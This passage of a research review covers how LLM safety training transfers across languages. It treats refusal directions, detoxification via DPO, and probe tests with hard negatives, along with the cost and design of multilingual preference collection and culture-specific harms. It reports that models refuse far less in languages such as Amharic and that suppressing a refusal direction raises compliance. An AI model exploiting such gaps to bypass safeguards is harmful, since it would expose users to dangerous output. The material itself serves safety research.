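$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Her figures don't quite support this conclusion. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a large effect with a Δ of about 0.63. Δ is also unstable when compliance starts near 100%. Suppressing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 89.5%, a Δ of 0.13, but the 95% confidence interval for the 89.5% figure runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, so the true effect could be zero. Her broader claim that sharing between languages is a matter of degree is better supported.

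The study covers one model and uses machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reached a more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026 about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its authors computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and asked how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

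$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_L)\,\frac{\lVert r_L\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

In the two-number example, the other language retains 25%. On real prompts, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters retained between −8% and 9%, except for Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit the local culture gave similar results to plain translations, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main cause of the low retention.

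In Llama, the differences in the four languages were about half as long as the English one. By the formula, that alone would leave about 50% of the signal. Most of the loss occurred because they pointed in other directions. Even in Swahili, the angle to the English direction was about 62 degrees, so "nearly parallel" is the wrong description for these languages.

Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili but only 9.8% in Amharic. This is consistent with the African study, where Amharic was the exception, with a negative retained share.

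The researchers warn that this evidence is correlational. They measured activations without changing them, so they can't show that the weak match with English causes the missing refusals. Tokenizers also split Amharic into so many fragments that the activations may be distorted before any safety mechanism acts. The researchers had no low-resource language with good safety training for comparison, so it is hard to say what a normal retained share would be. They also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of opening with one of a set of stock refusals, but this estimate would miss refusals worded differently or written in another language.

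The measurement may exaggerate the loss. A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic prompts usually scored higher. They used a direction pooled from ten languages, an earlier layer in Llama, and different prompts. Results from a single layer and a single direction are therefore weak evidence that a model's representation of harm does not extend to a language.

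### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The disagreement matters because it bears on whether a few examples in a language could repair the model's refusals in that language. Aziz and colleagues' main evidence that harm remains recognisable in low-resource languages is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and most of their languages scored above 0.85.

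Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts in this test were too easy to tell from the harmful ones, because they were ordinary instructions that differed in topic, style and even length. In similar sets, they found that prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69. They then trained a classifier on the activations of English prompts and tested it on nine other languages, once with easy harmless prompts and once with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. The table shows some of the results.

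| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With easy prompts, the classifier seems to work almost perfectly everywhere. With XSTest, it is barely better than a coin toss in Amharic.

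Poor translation could also explain the pattern, since one small model translated all the prompts. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same for translation quality, but the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but this comparison doesn't rule it out, because the back-translation score measures only overall similarity. The meaning of an XSTest prompt can depend on a single word, much as the question about hot-wiring a car became harmless in Bengali.

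The choice of layer also weakens the comparison. For each set of prompts, the researchers used the layer that worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for XSTest. Late layers tend to be more specific to one language, so some of the drop may come from reading a later layer. The number of tokens per word also explained part of the pattern, but with only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of a language's resources.

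Even so, the objection makes it less likely that missing feedback is the main problem in the least-resourced languages. With the adjustment that Aziz and colleagues tuned for each language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts were easy, so over-refusal is probably higher in everyday use. More feedback might sharpen the useful signal that remains in Swahili and Telugu, but Amharic may have too little signal for more feedback to help.

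### Detoxification in 17 languages

The strongest evidence that safety training carries over between languages comes from a safety task other than refusal. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models to continue a text without insults, threats or obscenity. They trained on 24,576 pairs, all in English, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to Google's Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier.

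| Model | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

This measure is strict, because an opening that leads to a toxic continuation only 2.5% of the time still has a 47% chance of counting as a failure. The average toxicity score also fell, from 0.121 to 0.028 for mGPT and from 0.184 to 0.063 for Llama 3. The mGPT results are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than results from a single run.

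The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained. Li and colleagues updated all the parameters of the two smallest models but, to save memory, less than 2% of the parameters in the others. Training also made every model's text less fluent by an automatic measure, and made the larger models' continuations less varied. BLOOM 7.1B kept its scores on multiple-choice tests in four languages.

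### Shared neurons and sentence retrieval

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT's feed-forward layers, which make up much of a language model. Leaving out minor terms, such a layer takes in activations *x* and adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

$$\mathrm{output}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j\cdot x)\; v_j$$

The key vector *k_j* determines which inputs activate neuron *j*, and φ is a fixed function that is large when the input matches *k_j* well. The value vector *v_j* determines which words the neuron then makes more likely.

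Li and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to it. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active when mGPT continued the provocative English openings. Many of the value vectors promoted related words in several languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Openings in other languages also activated these neurons. When the researchers turned down all 36, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also made the same neurons less active in every language. On this account, training in English reduces toxicity in other languages because it makes neurons that many languages share less active.

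Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give a reason to doubt that this is the whole mechanism. In four models, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else as it was before training. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes spread across a very large number of neurons. The experiment was in English and didn't include mGPT, so it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues. But it shows that strongly suppressing a neuron can reduce toxicity even if DPO mostly works in other ways.

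The transfer could still come from shared representations, because the argument doesn't depend on 36 particular neurons. Suppose training changes a neuron's key vector by Δ*k*. The neuron's input then changes by Δ*k*·*x* for an English sentence and by Δ*k*·*x′* for its translation, where *x* and *x′* are the model's representations of the two sentences. These changes are nearly equal if *x* and *x′* are close, but if they are very different, training on one sentence may do little for the other. This is an example of the similarity *K* in the formula for how training on one prompt affects another.

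Li and colleagues tested the idea with sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often the English sentence with the closest representation in mGPT was the correct translation. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy gained more from English training. The correlation was 0.73, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in gains between languages. Spanish, Italian, Dutch and other close relatives of English did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least and were among the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Relatedness to English, amount of text and similarity of representation tend to go together, so the correlation can't show which matters most.

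Retrieval could be a useful early warning for developers because it needs only a few hundred translated sentences and no safety training, but Li and colleagues tested it on toxicity, not refusals. Similar reasoning motivates methods that train only the safety components languages share, such as the one Miao and colleagues used.

### Does detoxification transfer better than refusal?

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusals transferred poorly. The difference may arise because a model must recognise what the user wants before it can refuse, and it switches to a refusal only if the signal of harm is strong enough. In the toy model with a refusal threshold, a language that kept 20% of the English signal lost nearly all of its refusals. Detoxification may work more gradually. If training makes hostile words less likely in proportion to the signal, a language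 with 20% of the signal would keep about 20% of the benefit. The model also only has to choose milder words, which doesn't require inferring anyone's intentions.

Later evidence makes it less clear that this difference exists. In the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, English-only DPO cut unsafe answers by more than 90% in both Llama models. The reduction in Li and colleagues' Llama 3 8B was 69%. The measures differ too much to compare directly, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' training may have partly restored refusal behavior from earlier training, but refusal can evidently transfer very well between well-resourced languages.

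Detoxification does not always transfer either. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language at a time. Training on Spanish or German lowered its average toxicity score from 23 to about 13. Training on English raised it by 2 points, and training on Hindi or Chinese raised it by 8 to 10. The English result is weak evidence about transfer, because toxicity rose slightly in English too, so there was no improvement to carry over. The method was also much weaker than Li and colleagues' method, with far fewer examples and no toxic sentences for comparison.

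The languages tested may explain more of the contrast than the task does. The studies that found poor transfer of refusals included languages such as Kamba, Igbo and Javanese. Li and colleagues tested only languages that the Perspective API supports, none of them low-resource. Even among these, toxicity fell least in languages that made up little of mGPT's pretraining data.

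## Collecting preference judgements from speakers of many languages, and the cost

When a model's refusals carry over poorly from English to another language, the most direct remedy is to ask speakers of that language to judge answers written in it. NVIDIA and Meta have both published large collections of such judgements. Neither company set out to gather harmful requests or covered a language with very little text, so the collections would do little to improve a model's refusals in Amharic. But they are well documented, and a safety project would have to follow the same steps to collect its own judgements.

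### Two earlier collections

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an early multilingual attempt in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them as the assistant, and rated one another's answers. Volunteers wrote most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, which are in 35 languages. The guidelines told people playing the assistant to discourage or decline requests for illegal content, so the dataset should contain some refusals. But nobody controlled which languages the volunteers used, and English and Spanish dominate. Spanish is so common because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicised the project. A few very active users also contributed much of the data.

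For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid participants and chose them more carefully, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 models. All participants spoke English, and only about 1% of the comparisons are in another language. PRISM is therefore useful for studying how preferences differ between people, but not for measuring how well a model answers in a language such as Tajik.

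### Languages and prompts

A project first has to decide which languages to cover and where to find requests in them. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took the multilingual prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. They kept roughly the same mix of languages. Of the 8,063 non-English samples, 30.2% are in Chinese and about 10% each are in Korean, French and Spanish. Polish and Indonesian have fewer than 180 samples each. Indonesian, in class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' resource scale, has the fewest resources of the 13 languages. Prompts from real users reflect what people ask, but languages whose speakers rarely used ChatGPT in early 2023 will hardly appear.

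NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe prompts beforehand and told raters to skip any that remained, whatever the user's intentions. One example in the guidelines is a novelist who asks how a hero might improvise a bomb to escape from prison. Raters also skipped requests for medical, legal and financial advice. The dataset therefore lacks many of the borderline requests that test a model's judgement.

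The data does contain one lesson about refusal. Raters ticked a box when an answer refused without good reason, and that answer would normally lose the comparison. A model trained on these pairs could learn not to refuse harmless requests in Korean without learning which requests it should refuse. If a developer used no other Korean feedback, the model might even start to answer more of the harmful ones.

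Meta combined two sources of prompts for its Community Alignment dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had a Llama model write 1,146 everyday requests in English, which professional translators put into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Many people judged the same requests, so researchers can compare their preferences directly. Raters also wrote prompts, which added subjects the researchers had not thought of. The instructions for the preset prompts ruled out hate speech, terrorism, mental health, politics and several other sensitive subjects, so this dataset too provides little data on refusal.

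Native speakers have written harmful prompts on a small scale. Peppin and colleagues describe paying speakers of eight languages to write the Aya red-teaming prompts. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) includes safety among the ten categories of its 522 Indonesian prompts.

### Answers that differ enough to compare

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Using different models may still not give raters much variety in values, because Meta's researchers found that models can be surprisingly alike in the values they express.

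Researchers asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers to everyday prompts. They had picked the answers to represent opposite ends of two scales from research on values around the world. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The English answers of 21 leading models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

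Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One rater would prefer an answer that draws on faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, both raters will pick a secular answer, and the dataset will not show their disagreement. Collecting more judgements of the same four answers would not reveal it.

If each answer independently has a probability *p* of expressing some value, the chance that at least one of *k* answers expresses it is

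$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When the researchers sampled four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts on average. The formula then gives a *p* of about 4%. At that rate, reaching 60% would take at least 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater could compare.

Zhang and colleagues found a much cheaper way to get varied answers, by asking a single model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set includes one kind of answer, another of the same kind is less likely.

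They then tested whether a model could learn a preference for traditional answers from such data. An automated judge picked the more traditional answer in each pair, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on its choices, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The trained model's answers beat the untrained version's 56% of the time when the training pairs came from PRISM's original answers by 21 models, and 81% of the time when they came from deliberately different answers by one model. Because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, the experiment shows that the preference became learnable but doesn't show whether people would like the trained model better.

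The benefit may be smaller outside English. The models' answers leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic. If a project sampled four of its answers to each prompt, at most 16% of the sets would contain a refusal, and raters of the other sets would have no refusal to prefer. A safety project in a language where the model refuses this rarely would need to add a refusal to each set.

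### Recruiting and testing raters

NVIDIA hired its multilingual raters through Translated, a translation company, which required fluency in the language they rated. Meta used a data-labelling platform and, outside India, accepted only native speakers. In India, raters worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better.

Meta's raters began with ten practice tasks. Some were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. Anyone who failed two such tests had to leave. Raters worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the real task only after passing at least 85% of its tests. Auditors also read samples of the raters' written explanations. Meta removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

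It also removed people it suspected of using AI tools to write their explanations. This cheating is especially damaging in a multilingual project. If a rater asks a chatbot which Hindi answer is better, the project pays for the chatbot's answer, which may reflect preferences learned mostly in English.

Even with a large budget, Meta could not recruit the sample it wanted. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the raters in India were men. The company recruited again and then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

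Both companies asked for explanations in English. Meta also wrote its instructions in English and screened raters for some knowledge of the language. Using English let one team check the work in every language, but it excluded people who speak only Hindi or only Portuguese, as Meta's researchers acknowledge. These people probably depend most on a model being safe in their own language, because they can't switch to English when it isn't. A project could instead hire auditors in each language, which would cost more, or translate the explanations by machine and accept some errors.

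### What raters should judge

NVIDIA gave its raters long written rules. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness, clarity and helpfulness. They then compared the two answers by choosing one of six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also declare both answers invalid.

The rules penalise replies in the wrong language. A reply to a Chinese prompt loses two points for clarity if it is in English and four if it is in Japanese. The smaller penalty for English rests on the assumption that users can read it, which many cannot. Training on these scores would also do too little to discourage a fault that Krasnodębska and colleagues saw in their smaller model, which often answered Slovak prompts in another language.

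Meta told its raters to follow their own opinions and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. These instructions suit a study of how values differ, but they are risky for harmful requests because some raters will prefer the answer that does what the user asked.

Rating guidelines can easily leave out safety, as they did in the Indonesian project. Two groups of native speakers scored five models' answers to each prompt for relevance and fluency, then picked an overall favourite. Neither score measured harm, so raters could choose a dangerous but fluent and relevant answer over a refusal, even on a prompt written to test safety. Raters need an explicit rule for such prompts, including how to treat an answer that refuses but then gives some of the information.

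### Agreement and filtering

Three to five people judged each sample in HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA discarded a sample if anyone had called both answers invalid. For each remaining sample, it kept the three ratings closest to one another, dropped the sample if these differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Negative ratings favour the first answer. If five people give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the final rating is 2 after rounding, and the ratings from the two people who preferred the first answer don't count.

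Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.857 for the multilingual part. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the version they used penalises disagreements by the square of their size:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference between ratings of the same sample}}{\text{mean squared difference between ratings paired at random}}$$

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. By the usual standards 0.857 is very high, but the researchers calculated it after removing samples with large disagreements. If three raters chose among the six options entirely at random, their ratings would fall within two points about 28% of the time, and those samples would be kept. For the kept samples, the numerator is about 1.5 and the denominator 8.6, and one minus their ratio gives a kappa of 0.83.

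The filter would drop even fewer samples from five raters choosing at random. At least three of them must favour the same answer, and the three options on that side are never more than two points apart, so no sample would be dropped for disagreement.

The real raters were surely not choosing at random. Reward models trained on the full dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can recognise better answers. But only a fifth of that dataset is multilingual, so the score is weak evidence about raters working in Polish or Indonesian. The share of samples that the filter removed in each language would be much more informative than kappa.

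Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) ran a more convincing check in *CARE*. Their dataset contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers rated nine models' answers to each question from 1 to 10. People who had not helped build the dataset then rated the answers to 75 of the questions in each language. Their agreement with the original raters was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The dataset leaves out highly controversial subjects, so agreement on a safety dataset would probably be lower.

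Filtering out disagreement makes sense if it comes from carelessness, but if people in two regions disagree about whether an answer is insulting, the filter deletes the smaller region's view. Meta instead kept the individual choices of at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree before deciding what the model should do.

### A formula for the cost

Most of the cost of such a project is people's time:

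$$\text{cost} = L \times N \times R \times t \times w + \text{overhead}$$

*L* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of comparisons per language, *R* is the number of raters per comparison, *t* is the hours per judgement and *w* is the hourly wage.

Suppose a project wants 3,000 comparisons in each language, close to the 2,889 training pairs per language in RefusEU. Suppose also that three people judge each comparison and each takes five minutes. That is 750 hours of work per language. At $18 an hour, the wage of the Chinese and Arabic raters in CARE, it costs $13,500 for one language, or $310,500 for 23 languages.

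Five minutes is a guess, but it seems reasonable given PRISM, whose participants spent 70 minutes on average, or just under four minutes for each of the 27,172 turns they rated, including time for a survey. Judgements under NVIDIA's rules probably took longer, because raters also had to score and explain each answer. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the total.

| Change to the example | One language | 23 languages |
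|---|---|---|
| None | $13,500 | $310,500 |
| One rater per comparison | $4,500 | $103,500 |
| Five raters per comparison | $22,500 | $517,500 |
| Ten minutes per judgement | $27,000 | $621,000 |
| $28 an hour | $21,000 | $483,000 |
| $90 an hour | $67,500 | $1,552,500 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest hourly rates that Meta's supplier paid. At those rates, and at five minutes each, the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment would have cost between $0.5 million and $1.7 million in wages.

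Overhead includes recruitment, practice tasks, audits, translation, the supplier's margin and payment for judgements that the project later throws away. If filtering removes a fifth of the comparisons, a project needs to collect 3,750 to end up with 3,000, and the wages for one language rise to $16,875. Practice can be expensive too. Half of Meta's raters completed 26 conversations or fewer, so ten practice tasks would add a lot to their work.

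A project can also save money by using fewer raters per question. CARE needed second opinions on only a small sample of its questions. If raters are right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, but the same money would buy three times as many comparisons if each had only one rater. Extra raters are most useful where the project needs to measure disagreement.

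Having raters judge several answers to each prompt also lowers the cost. Wiyono and colleagues obtained 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts this way, nearly eight per prompt. But pairs that share a prompt overlap, so a model probably learns less from eight of them than from eight pairs with different prompts.

Careful collection may also reduce how much data a project needs. Guo and colleagues found that training on CARE improved cultural awareness more than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large. Gemma 2 9B's average score rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones. Mistral 7B, which started from much lower scores, barely improved in Chinese or Japanese. These tests measure cultural knowledge rather than refusals, but they suggest that good feedback can do little for a model that handles a language badly.

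### What people earn

Published pay rates for this kind of work vary widely. Meta's supplier paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a multilingual test of models that operate software, paid an average of $15. NVIDIA gives no hourly figure but says that active raters at Translated earn at least the local minimum wage.

Some projects pay by the item. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which collects exam questions in many languages, offers contributors either co-authorship of the paper or $0.50 to $0.70 per question, falling to $0.05 after 2,000 questions. Piece rates make a budget predictable, but contributors earn less per hour when the work is slow. A difficult language or a missing keyboard layout could easily slow someone to five minutes per question, which would pay $6.00 to $8.40 an hour.

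The cost of translation also depends mostly on the hours worked, especially when people correct machine translations. For *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a set of image captions, university students corrected machine translations into nine languages. They earned 223% of the local minimum wage, and the researchers told them to expect about six hours of work. At $18 an hour, six hours would cost $108 per language. Correcting 3,000 prompts with two long answers each would take far longer.

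*GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, argues that researchers should publish how much they pay, rather than just stating that they paid. It set its own rates by country and level of experience. Setting pay by country keeps wages in line with local living costs, but two people can then earn very different amounts for the same judgement.

### Collecting votes from the public

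Using volunteers avoids the cost of annotators' wages. The French government's compar:IA website lets anyone put a question to two unnamed chatbots, vote for the better answer and then see which models wrote the two answers. By February 2026, it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from unpaid users (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The government still pays for staff and for running the models.

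This approach depends on a large public and on institutions that will promote the site. About 89% of the prompts are in French. Danish, the first language the team expanded to, had 1,240 prompts, and Portuguese had 234, slightly fewer than Latin. The team aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. That may be realistic for Danish, but it would be much harder for a language with fewer speakers online or without support from a ministry.

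Unlike NVIDIA, the project keeps toxic and sensitive content in its published conversations to support safety research, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Compar:IA conversations*. The prompts could therefore show what harmful requests French speakers really make. The votes are less suitable for teaching refusal, because a person who asks for something harmful may well vote for the chatbot that provides it. Termignon and colleagues also warn that comparing two answers can fail to capture safety at all. They don't know who their voters are, since the site asks for no personal details. Licences also prevent developers from training on some of the models' answers.

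### Languages with few available raters

In many languages, the main difficulty is finding people. PRISM's researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Outside Britain and the United States, they could set up studies in only 33 countries, even though a country needed just two eligible workers to qualify. Volunteers can be just as scarce. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) reports 87 volunteer evaluations in Arabic but only 23 in Vietnamese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

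Online marketplaces reach some languages that research platforms miss. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a synthetic speech project, needed three native speakers in each of ten languages. The researchers hired most of them, including speakers of Oromo and Shona, through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each person $80 for the whole task. They recruited Hausa and Yoruba speakers directly from their communities, which takes time and local contacts that the wage in the formula does not cover.

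A small group of raters also limits what the data can show. If the same three people make every judgement in Oromo, high agreement means only that those three agree, and they may all come from one city or university. The raters' privacy is harder to protect too. The GENDIS team had three annotators per country and reported their backgrounds only for each group as a whole, because individual details could have identified them.

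### Exposure to harmful material

In its report, NVIDIA foresees no particular risks to raters because it had removed unsafe prompts and answers beforehand. A safety project can't protect raters this way because it needs them to judge harmful requests.

A safety project can still limit how much each person reads. The MPR-GUI project restricted its annotators to one or two hours a day for two weeks, to protect their well-being and the quality of their work, even though they were only viewing software screens. If a safety project applied the same limit to the 750 hours in the example, three raters working two hours a day would need 125 days. Finishing in two weeks, working every day, would take about 27 raters, which may be more than the project can find in a language where raters are scarce. With fewer raters, the project would take longer or each person would have to read more each day.

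Raters also need a way to complain without losing work. Scale AI, which supplied raters for the English parts of NVIDIA's dataset, offers an anonymous hotline. Translated lets raters appeal against bad reviews and limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work. Beyond these general labour protections, people who read violent or abusive text would need a clear warning before they start, the right to skip any item without losing pay, and access to counselling.

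The most effective way to protect raters may be to ask them fewer questions. The preferred answer to a plainly harmful request is already known to be a refusal, so raters don't need to read a dangerous answer in full to rank it lower. They could check that the refusal is polite and well written in their language, and spend most of their time on borderline requests, where their judgement matters most.

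### Spending a fixed budget

If feedback in one language helps related ones, whether it is worth paying for feedback in both Czech and Slovak depends on how much feedback in one helps the other and on the cost of starting work in another language.

Suppose a project has $27,000 for two related languages. Each comparison costs $4.50, as in the example, and recruiting and training raters costs another $4,500 per language. A comparison in one language is worth a fraction *s* of a comparison in the other.

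| Plan | Comparisons collected | Effective total, first language | Effective total, second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | 2,000 in each | 2,000 + 2,000*s* | 2,000 + 2,000*s* |
| First language only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000*s* |

If *s* is 0.5, the second language gets the equivalent of 3,000 comparisons when the project covers both languages and 2,500 when it covers only the first. If *s* is above two-thirds, the second language does better when the project spends everything on the first. Without the start-up cost, the second language would do better with data of its own whenever *s* was below 1.

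The evidence on *s* is mixed. In the RefusEU results, *s* was above 1 for English and several other languages in the smaller Llama model, so collecting separately in Slovak would be poor value, but English alone left gaps in the larger model. Dang and colleagues found that five languages could stand in for 23 with one of the two training methods they tried, though they measured general answer quality, not refusals. If the same held for refusals, the cost at the prices above would fall from $310,500 to $67,500.

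Since *s* varies between models and languages, it makes sense to test each language before collecting feedback in it. A developer could first train on English and whatever other feedback it already has, then pay three raters to judge the model's answers to 300 harmful and harmless prompts in each language. At the same pay and time per judgement, this would cost $1,350 a language, or $31,050 for all 23. If eight languages needed their own feedback, testing all 23 and collecting feedback in those eight would cost $139,050, less than half the cost of collecting it in all 23.

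The answers to the harmless prompts would help show whether the model understands a language well enough for 3,000 comparisons to be worth the cost.

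## Harms that depend on language and culture

Even if a model refused every request in Tajik that it refused in English, it would still miss some harms, because English safety data contains few examples of them. It may not recognise a slur against a small minority in another country, praise for a local militia, denial of a massacre that got little foreign coverage, or a request that breaks a local law. In the toy model above, the harm signal *h* would be low for such requests in every language, including English.

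Tests translated from English can also miss harms specific to other cultures. Many tenants in South Korea pay their landlord a large lump-sum deposit called *jeonse*, which attracts fraudsters. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that translating general English prompts about fraud would not uncover this scam. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes how XSafety was created, notes that translated sentences may not represent the harms of other cultures.

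### Global and local harms

Aakanksha and colleagues call a harm global if people recognise it almost everywhere, as in the question "How do I hire a hitman?" Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture, its history or its everyday speech. One of their Filipino examples is the question of why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, so the question implies that a real injustice is justified.

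English-speaking countries have local harms too. In Aakanksha and colleagues' dataset, native speakers labelled 42% of the English prompts as local, compared with 49% of the Filipino and 19% of the Arabic. Models trained on English safety data therefore probably learn a good deal about harms specific to English-speaking countries. The wide range across languages may also mean that annotators understood "local" differently.

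Slurs are especially difficult because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and a sign of solidarity from another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an English test in which four hate speech detectors classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Teaching a model more Filipino slurs could help it catch abuse, but might also make it refuse harmless requests from the people those slurs target.

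Sabadin and colleagues argue that detectors should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. Pressing a child to keep a secret is the same act in any language, though the words differ. If they are right, training in one language may transfer to many local harms more easily than it seems. They have not tested this part of their argument, and two of the three work for a company that sells safety tools. They did test five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

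### The Aya red-teaming experiments

Aakanksha and colleagues studied whether training on global harms also reduces local ones. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, about a third of which concern local harms.

Only a small part of this material went into training. The researchers took 50 global and 50 local human-written prompts per language and used Command R+, a Cohere model, to rephrase them and write variations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Because no person judged the answers, any mistake GPT-4 made about the meaning of a local insult became part of the feedback.

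The researchers mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones and trained Aya 23 8B in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful outputs by 54.7% on a set of English prompts translated into the other languages. Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced them by 56.6%, so adding DPO did not make the model safer on this test. DPO did improve general quality, raising the model's win rate against the original on ordinary prompts from 67.4% to 71%.

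The paper's introduction reports that harm fell by at least 37% in every language, but its detailed results give 32.1% for French on prompts written by native speakers. Harmful outputs fell by 72.4% in Hindi and 79.0% in Arabic. In French, harmful answers to local prompts became more common after training, even though the overall rate fell.

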